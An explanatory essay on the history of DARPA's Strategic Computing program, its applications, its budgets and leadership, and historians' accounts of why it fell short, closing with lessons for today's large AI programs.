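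The Good Science Project argues that the ALV may have done more to shape the technology base than the other two original applications combined, because it made researchers work on a practical problem. The essay takes many of its facts from a later history of the program, so its more favorable view rests on largely the same evidence. The NavLab supports part of the argument. Driving on real roads gave Carnegie Mellon's research a clear direction, but the university made its main advances on the NavLab, which had no demonstration schedule. Its success is a good argument for giving researchers a concrete problem, but not for setting deadlines to solve it.

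### Advice for pilots and admirals

The Pilot's Associate was supposed to act as an extra crew member. Its five expert systems would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. In February 1986 DARPA chose two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft. The companies paid half the cost, hoping for an advantage when the Air Force ordered its next fighter.

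Lockheed's system did well in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evading an attack. But it took 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight. The expert systems also sometimes gave conflicting advice, because each pursued its own objective. Lockheed's engineers responded by building a map of the pilot's possible plans and goals, which the software used to infer the pilot's intentions.

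Soon after the 1988 demonstration, DARPA told the Air Force to stop experimenting and produce something it could install in an existing aircraft, using available computers. The engineers turned to more conservative designs. DARPA declared the final demonstration, in June 1992, a success, but Carl Lizza, who had managed the project for the Air Force, considered the project a failure. No such system entered service in the 1990s.

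According to the Good Science Project, Lizza and the chief engineer, Sheila Banks, had written in 1991 that the design often needed "nonexistent technology", including better ways to reason under uncertainty and to predict what a pilot would do. They considered finding these gaps part of the project's purpose, which is a reasonable defense of it as research, but DARPA had by then ordered a product.

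The Navy's battle management program was more successful. DARPA set up a test bed near the operations center at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor. The test bed received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect real operations. The first expert system, installed in June 1986, tracked the readiness of ships and helped decide where to send them. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes work that took the staff about 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely. A second system, which compared American and hostile forces, was also fully operational by the late 1980s.

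Working beside naval staff let DARPA get its requirements from the Navy instead of guessing at them. Officers tried each version on current data and told the developers what was wrong or missing, and the developers corrected the rules and displays. According to the Good Science Project, the prototype was already in place, so the Navy avoided most of the usual trouble of installing a new system.

A related project aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* shows how much contact between researchers and users mattered. Carnegie Mellon's researchers had no security clearances, so they developed the software with invented data. Twice a year they sent a new version to a Navy laboratory, which added the secret information and removed it before returning the system. The researchers never saw how officers used the real knowledge base. The Navy still found the system useful, although it could not keep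 up with events in real time.

The Navy's task was also easier. Its data arrived as reports about known ships, whereas the ALV had to interpret raw images. Staff officers could wait 90 minutes for an answer and reject a bad one, but a pilot under attack could do neither. Good relations with the user don't fully explain the difference, because the Air Force was also closely involved in the Pilot's Associate.

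DARPA's most celebrated application, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), came late and was also modest. It helped military planners decide which ships and aircraft should move troops and equipment, how to load them and which routes they should take. Planning a large move by hand could take weeks. DART, which Steve Cross managed at DARPA, cut the work to hours and could produce several alternative plans. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the military used it to plan the move of the Army's VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

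People often repeat the claim, usually credited to DARPA, that DART repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in 30 years, in one version by 1995. A narrower claim is that DART's contribution to the Gulf War justified what SC alone had spent on AI. DARPA had an obvious interest in such claims, and any figure depends on what the same deployment would have cost without DART. The record of DART's use in the war is firmer evidence of its value.

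### Budgets and changes of leadership

Kahn, Cooper and Conway left DARPA within a few months of one another in 1985, before they had agreed on how to bring the program's parts together. By the end of that year, only a handful of the program's planners were still at the agency.

The program's funding then fell short. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. He exempted military personnel and the Strategic Defense Initiative, so other defense programs had to absorb the cuts those two would have taken.

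| Fiscal year | Planned for SC in 1983 | Available to SC |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

Over these four years SC received about a quarter less than planned. Part of the 1985 shortfall came from the transfer of gallium arsenide research, but the later cuts hurt work already under way. Squires protected his prototype computers, whose 1986 budget fell only from $19.5 million to $18.7 million. The money for their software tools, algorithms and performance studies fell from $20.8 million to $6.2 million. DARPA also bought fewer prototypes for researchers to program. These choices help explain why parallel computers advanced much faster than the software for them.

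Some people in the program blamed the cuts for its failure to achieve more. The cuts did delay machines that the applications needed, but they could not have caused DARPA to hire the ALV's builder before its suppliers, which happened more than a year earlier.

Each new manager also had a different idea of how to join the parts. Ohlander wanted one contractor in each branch of AI to build a complete working system from the other groups' components. Each contractor could experiment without worrying about demonstrations and give the applications an improved system every two years or so. Ohlander drafted this plan in 1985, after leaving DARPA. The agency never formally adopted it, but his successors followed parts of it.

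Amarel, who arrived that September, doubted that components developed separately would fit together. He wanted researchers to work directly on one contractor's system, and he encouraged Carnegie Mellon to concentrate on the NavLab instead of integrating other groups' software. In 1986 he removed an administrative barrier by merging the computing office with the one that ran the ALV, but he spent much of his two years defending the budget.

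Schwartz, his successor, rejected a coordinated push toward machine intelligence. He compared DARPA to a swimmer struggling against the current and thought it should behave like a surfer, waiting for a promising wave and riding it. He thought parallel computing was such a wave and AI was not. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, although he started funding neural network research. His approach avoided spending money on problems nobody knew how to solve, but it left the applications without the AI they needed.

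### The turn to high performance computing

In 1989 DARPA put Squires in charge of SC. He wrote a plan for a second phase, to run from 1990 to 1995, but DARPA never released it. The plan required each part of the program to put its results into a form that others could use, which addressed a serious gap in the original. Squires compared this to a food chain, in which a chip designer's product feeds a computer designer, whose machine feeds someone else's work. The plan kept the pyramid but put machine intelligence under "software" instead of giving it its own layer.

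By then Squires was more interested in building a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second. Scientists wanted such machines, which were better suited to their calculations than to most AI programs. In 1987 and 1989 the White House science office proposed a federal program in high performance computing, using ideas and methods from SC's architecture work. The program would concentrate on "grand challenges" such as predicting the climate, designing drugs and understanding nuclear fusion. Congress established the program by law in 1991.

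Under the 1983 plan, the applications were supposed to determine what computers DARPA built. Squires largely reversed that logic, because he already had a type of computer and was looking for problems that suited it. But the demand was real, as researchers were asking for more computing time and the number of supercomputers in the United States had grown from about 60 in 1983 to about 400 by March 1989.

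DARPA gradually stopped publicizing SC. It published no annual report on the program after 1988, and its director did not mention SC by name at the budget hearings of March 1990. In 1991 DARPA split its computing office in two, separating the layers that SC had tried to connect. One office took software and AI, and the other, under Squires, took computer hardware.

In the spring of 1993 rival manufacturers complained that DARPA favored Thinking Machines and Intel, which together held about two-thirds of the market for massively parallel computers. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in May that DARPA had overemphasized hardware while the software remained too primitive to make the machines useful. It also found that DARPA had made no major purchases of new machines from the two companies' competitors. The report concerned high performance computing,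 but the imbalance it described had begun under Strategic Computing. Squires lost his post in August.

SC had ended on June 30, with no announcement. Accounts that the Defense Department released in 1998 put its total cost at $1,000,417,775.68, but they do not show whether DARPA had spent this money or only committed it. DARPA never gave Congress a formal explanation of what the program had achieved.

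## Explanations of the failure and lessons for directed AI programs, 2002 to 2026

In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), the fullest attempt to explain what happened, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude that the program "failed for want of connection". By connection they mean joining people, components and users into one working system.

DARPA's managers, the university researchers and the companies that turned research into products had to agree on what they were building. The chips had to work in the new computers, and the computers had to run the AI software. Military or commercial users also had to want the result and be able to use it. The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) fell short in all these respects, with late suppliers, ill-fitting software and a reluctant Army.

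Roland and Shiman took part of their framework from Thomas Hughes, whose *Networks of Power* (1983) describes how people built the first electrical systems. Hughes observed that a large system advances unevenly, like the front line of an army. He called a lagging component that holds back the rest a "reverse salient". Early direct-current systems, for example, could not send power far at a reasonable cost. Successful system builders find the lagging component and concentrate money and talent on it until it catches up.

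AI software was SC's reverse salient, the component that lagged behind the rest of the system. Squires spent some of his architecture money on software, and for a while he insisted that new computers run real applications as well as standard tests. He seems to have given up during the budget crisis of 1986 and 1987. Schwartz then withdrew money from expert systems because they were lagging, which was the opposite of what Hughes's system builders did.

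Another theory, from the economist Giovanni Dosi, is that the engineers in a field share a view of which methods are promising, and this keeps their work on a "technological trajectory" until results or circumstances redirect it. SC's trajectory first led toward machine intelligence but ended at high performance computing. Roland and Shiman thought neither theory quite fit SC, because its managers could not or would not bring the lagging component up to the level of the rest, and they were handling more trajectories at once than Dosi had considered.

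A manager can't use either theory to tell whether a lagging component needs more money or an idea that nobody has had yet. Roland and Shiman make this distinction by comparing SC with Apollo. The Apollo spacecraft had more than seven million parts, but they were all "in hand or within reach", and NASA could spend more on any that lagged. SC's components still had to be invented, and the historians doubted that any plan could connect them in advance.

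The contrast is a little too simple, because Apollo also had far more money. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) puts the cost of landing a person on the moon at $318 billion in today's dollars. SC's $1 billion would be perhaps $2 billion to $3 billion today, so Apollo cost at least a hundred times as much. Its managers could afford many more attempts at a hard problem.

### How the historians worked

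DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's book on the program. When the two historians met Squires in November 1992, he wanted them to rely mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues and to write the story as they saw it. Roland and Shiman wanted documents to check the interviews against. DARPA's agents insisted on an "acceptable" manuscript, but Duke University, Roland's employer, would promise only the historians' best effort.

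Howard Frank, who later took over DARPA's computing office, decided to cancel the contract for the history. He reasoned that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. He relented, then withdrew support again. Roland ended the project early after a promise of more money was never put in writing.

The historians Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's files. The computing office had lost or thrown away much of its archive during a move, and their requests for e-mail mostly met with laughter. They interviewed more than 50 people and found better documents in former employees' garages, attics and basements than DARPA gave them.

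Their account is therefore strongest on what the managers planned and argued about, which several people remembered and surviving papers could often confirm. It is weaker on money, and Roland had to file a public-records request to learn what the program had cost. Evidence that comes largely from managers and contractors also lends itself to explanations about management. Later writers depend heavily on the book, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

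John Alic reviewed Roland and Shiman's book in *Computer technology* and found some errors. They wrote that Reagan practically doubled defense spending in his first year, but it rose by 18 percent. They also seemed unaware that another Pentagon program had a near-monopoly on research into silicon chips. According to Alic, most observers thought that near-monopoly was why DARPA had turned to gallium arsenide.

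### Poor coordination or missing inventions

Roland and Shiman give two explanations for SC's failure, poor coordination and missing components. If poor coordination was the main problem, the components should have been usable and better management could have joined them. Better management would have made much less difference if the components did not exist.

The vision work supports the second explanation. Carnegie Mellon had much more freedom with the NavLab than Martin Marietta had with the ALV, but Roland and Shiman wrote in 2002 that no NavLab vehicle had yet done what the 1983 plan promised for the ALV.

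In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of desert. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) reports that no vehicle got further than nine miles. Stanford won the next race, over 132 miles, in 2005, and its team gave much of the credit to machine learning. DARPA had also changed its management method, leaving each team to do its own integration. But the NavLab researchers had worked with similar freedom for years without producing such a vehicle.

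SC's successes support the same conclusion. Speech recognition reached its vocabulary target despite turnover among DARPA's managers, because its statistical methods kept improving. DART arrived after most of the original planners had left, and it needed neither computer vision nor a generic expert system.

Poor coordination still harmed the program. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing, none of which lasted long. The Good Science Project points out that the managers of the Pilot's Associate had no authority over the DARPA managers who funded the computers and speech software it needed.

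The Pilot's Associate shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Its expert systems gave conflicting advice even though Lockheed's engineers had carefully specified how the systems would communicate. Brachman, Gunning and Burke, who worked on integrated AI at DARPA, argue that joining intelligent programs requires reconciling their beliefs and intentions, which ordinary systems engineering does not do. Lockheed had to invent its map of the pilot's plans and goals to do this. The project also lacked a general method for recognizing an aircraft's maneuver and projecting where it would lead, which better coordination would not have supplied.

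The generic expert system had a similar problem because it lacked a method for making different kinds of reasoning work together. On this evidence, SC did not achieve machine intelligence because the necessary inventions were missing, and poor coordination caused some of the waste and delay. Roland and Shiman come close to this view in their last pages, where they find it hard to see how SC might have succeeded.

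An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the plan demanded. Suppose a system needs four components, each with an independent 70 percent chance of being ready on time. The chance that all four are ready is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. To raise that to 70 percent, each component would need a chance of about 91 percent. If joining the components also works only 70 percent of the time, the system's chance falls to 17 percent, and perfect coordination would only bring it back to 24 percent.

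But SC's components were not independent. Faster chips helped both speech and vision, and the budget cuts hurt most of the program at once. Suppose each component has a 90 percent chance of success in good conditions and a 50 percent chance in bad ones, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each component still has a 70 percent chance overall, but all four now succeed together 36 percent of the time.

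Technology from outside the program can also fill a gap. If outsiders supply substitutes for half of the components that fail, each component's chance rises to 85 percent. If the components are again independent, the system's chance rises to 52 percent. Sun's workstations replaced Lisp machines in this way, and a later NavLab vehicle used a laptop that had not come from SC. But nobody outside SC could supply software to interpret open country.

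### Other verdicts

*ARPA and SCI*, by Gwern Branwen, gives management even less weight. It argues that expert systems and robot vehicles disappointed because the methods did not work, the problems were too hard or the necessary computing power did not exist. Branwen thinks an agency like DARPA should look for technologies that are about to mature and fill the gaps other funders leave, much as Schwartz wanted to.

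It is hard to know beforehand which technologies are about to mature. In 1983 expert systems looked ready to many of the people DARPA consulted, and neural networks did not. Learning that a technology was premature only after it has failed does not help a funder. Still, DARPA had some warnings it could have used. Vision researchers gave Kelly slower forecasts than he wanted, and Brooks and Everett expressed doubts in 1984, when most of the money was still unspent.

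In *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020), Salisbury judges the results more harshly. She accepts that speech and language research reached military and commercial users, but considers this a small return on $1 billion. She also criticizes the plan for depending on scheduled breakthroughs. Her explanation is partly political. DARPA's leaders had good reason to exaggerate, because Congress had made the funding conditional on concrete objectives and milestones, and the agency was competing with other grand projects.

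Alic thought it would be misleading to call SC a failure, because new military systems took 15 to 20 years to reach the field and he was writing only ten years after the program ended. He also complained that Roland and Shiman had not compared SC's funding with what DARPA and other agencies were spending on similar work. Without that comparison, neither SC's admirers nor critics like Salisbury can tell how much of the progress would have happened anyway.

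In Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), the computer scientist Jonathan Bowen wondered what would have happened if DARPA had spent the money on networking. While SC was spending heavily on AI, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support. Roland and Shiman also regard networking as a major omission. Barry Leiner, who managed network research at DARPA, chose to keep it out of SC because, according to Branwen, he did not need the money and feared political attention. The National Science Foundation (NSF) later took the lead. More funding might have sped up the networks, but Berners-Lee's success with so little suggests that lack of money was not the main obstacle to the web.

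SC's defenders point to the researchers it trained and the components it delivered. Kahn had wanted to give a new generation of computer scientists money and equipment, and Roland and Shiman rank this infrastructure among the program's clearest successes. In another essay, the Good Science Project describes how Ohlander's computer-buying program helped AI researchers who could not otherwise afford the machines.

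Brachman, Gunning and Burke concede that the ALV and the Pilot's Associate did not succeed, but say they prepared the way for later research. They add that DARPA retreated from ambitious integrated AI systems after the Pilot's Associate, and that the disappointment may have helped start a mild "AI winter", a period of reduced interest and funding.

### Lessons and objections

Roland and Shiman's main advice, which would have pleased Kahn, is that a basic research program should develop a broad range of capabilities and leave the integration to others. But others might not do it. Brachman, Gunning and Burke observe that specialists in vision, language and reasoning tend to drift apart unless a sponsor gives them a reason to work together. The Navy's battle management system also benefited from contact between researchers and users from the start.

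Another lesson is to avoid early point solutions. Squires preferred instead to introduce one new technology at a time, and Intel's Touchstone computers, which SC funded, roughly followed this approach. The first, in March 1989, added input and output to an existing Intel processor. The next introduced a faster processor, and the third, called Delta, added more processors and a better communications network. DARPA intended Delta only to test the network, but researchers liked it so much that they raised money for a larger version, to which DARPA then contributed $9.3 million.

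But without a definite target, outsiders may be unable to judge progress. Regli, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026), in *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing*, describe a 2002 conference that set goals such as "systems you can count on". They find progress on those goals difficult to assess because most lacked specifics and measures. The desert race was also a point solution, and a very productive one. DARPA held it after another decade and a half of research on the components, so the lesson may be about when to set a target.

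DARPA could also have planned better for missing components by giving each application a substitute for anything that might arrive late and a date for deciding whether to use it. The main objection is that engineers who have an adequate substitute have less reason to push the research forward, as Martin Marietta's use of substitutes in the ALV illustrates. Planners can also prepare only for gaps they foresee, and the Pilot's Associate team discovered several by trying to build the system. A small prototype before the main contract might have revealed some of these more cheaply.

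Roland and Shiman want Congress to require a public review after any project on this scale. But managers who expect a review may choose safer goals or describe them more vaguely. This is a serious risk for DARPA, which by the historians' rough estimate fails in 85 percent of its attempts. A review at the end of a program will also miss its long-term effects.

A later review can catch some of these longer-term effects. Regli and colleagues describe a review in which researchers returned, after twenty years, to the security challenges they had set at a 2003 conference. The researchers judged the challenges unmet and gave reasons, including that they had underestimated how fast technology would change. An agency could likewise publish a program's costs and results when it ends, then review the longer-term effects later.

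### Present-day programs

Regli and colleagues treat SC as a good precedent for new "grand challenges" in computing. They write that its original aims "came to fruition" through later DARPA programs and private companies, citing self-driving vehicles and Apple's Siri. This is generous to SC, since Siri grew out of a DARPA program of the 2000s and the self-driving vehicles depended on methods SC did not have.

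One proposal is that a grand challenge should be important, ambitious, interdisciplinary, measurable and "barely feasible", with new ideas already on the horizon. The proposal does not apply these criteria to Strategic Computing (SC). By these criteria, the 1983 plan was clearly ambitious and fairly measurable, but Brooks and the vision researchers doubted that it was feasible.

Other writers compare AI development with the Manhattan Project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses that project and Apollo as analogies for a scenario in which the US government takes increasingly direct control of AI development and tries to build systems far smarter than human experts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes several corporate-funded "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way.

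Another comparison can be inferred from SC's history, though those works do not make it. A national project today would start with a method that already works and improves with more computing power, which SC's planners did not have. In that respect it would be closer to Apollo. But it would also need a reliable way to control systems smarter than the people running them. If researchers have not found one by the time the systems are ready, control will be the project's reverse salient, the lagging part that holds back the rest, and faster computers may not fix it. A schedule that assumed they would fix it would, like the 1983 plan, rely on breakthroughs arriving on time.

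The NSF's current approach looks more like Kahn's. NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes investments in new discoveries, in moving knowledge into American companies and in training a workforce. The resemblance to SC is again an inference, and it covers only the funding of a broad base.

### A route the plan did not contain

General-purpose AI models now do much of what DARPA wanted from the pyramid's AI layer. A single model can hold a conversation, understand speech, interpret images and plan a long task. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes the renewed interest in AI after 2000 to machine learning's successes in search, vision, speech and robotics.

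SC's planners expected separate groups to build programs for speech, vision, language and reasoning, and engineers to connect those programs afterward. A general-purpose model is a large neural network that learns many of these abilities from data, so much of the connecting happens during training. Kahn was right that general capabilities could serve many applications, but the expert systems he was counting on could not provide them. Branwen points out that one kind of neural network can now do everything from analyzing images to translating languages, whereas Amarel had said there was no single universal mechanism for solving problems.

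DARPA's investment in parallel computing was also sound, because neural networks require many calculations at once. But today's processors look little like the Connection Machine's.

Even if DARPA had chosen neural networks in 1983, its ten-year program would have ended about a decade too soon for them to work well. Branwen cites the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who explained that they worked poorly then because computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had some details of the networks wrong. A thousandfold increase in speed takes ten doublings, or 20 years if speed doubles every two years.

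The history of neural networks gives some support to the case for a broad base. Stanford Report's *The cognitive research behind AI's rise* (2024) credits federally funded research on human cognition with unexpectedly laying the groundwork for today's AI. But SC's planners followed the judgment of the field's leading researchers, and so largely left neural networks out of the technology base until Schwartz arrived. A broad base therefore has to include some work that leading researchers doubt.

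In 2020, Brachman, Gunning and Burke argued that general intelligence would require a carefully designed architecture to integrate perception, knowledge, reasoning and learning. General-purpose models support their view that these abilities must be closely integrated. But the models' developers achieved much of that integration by training larger networks on more data, without specifying how each ability should connect to the others.
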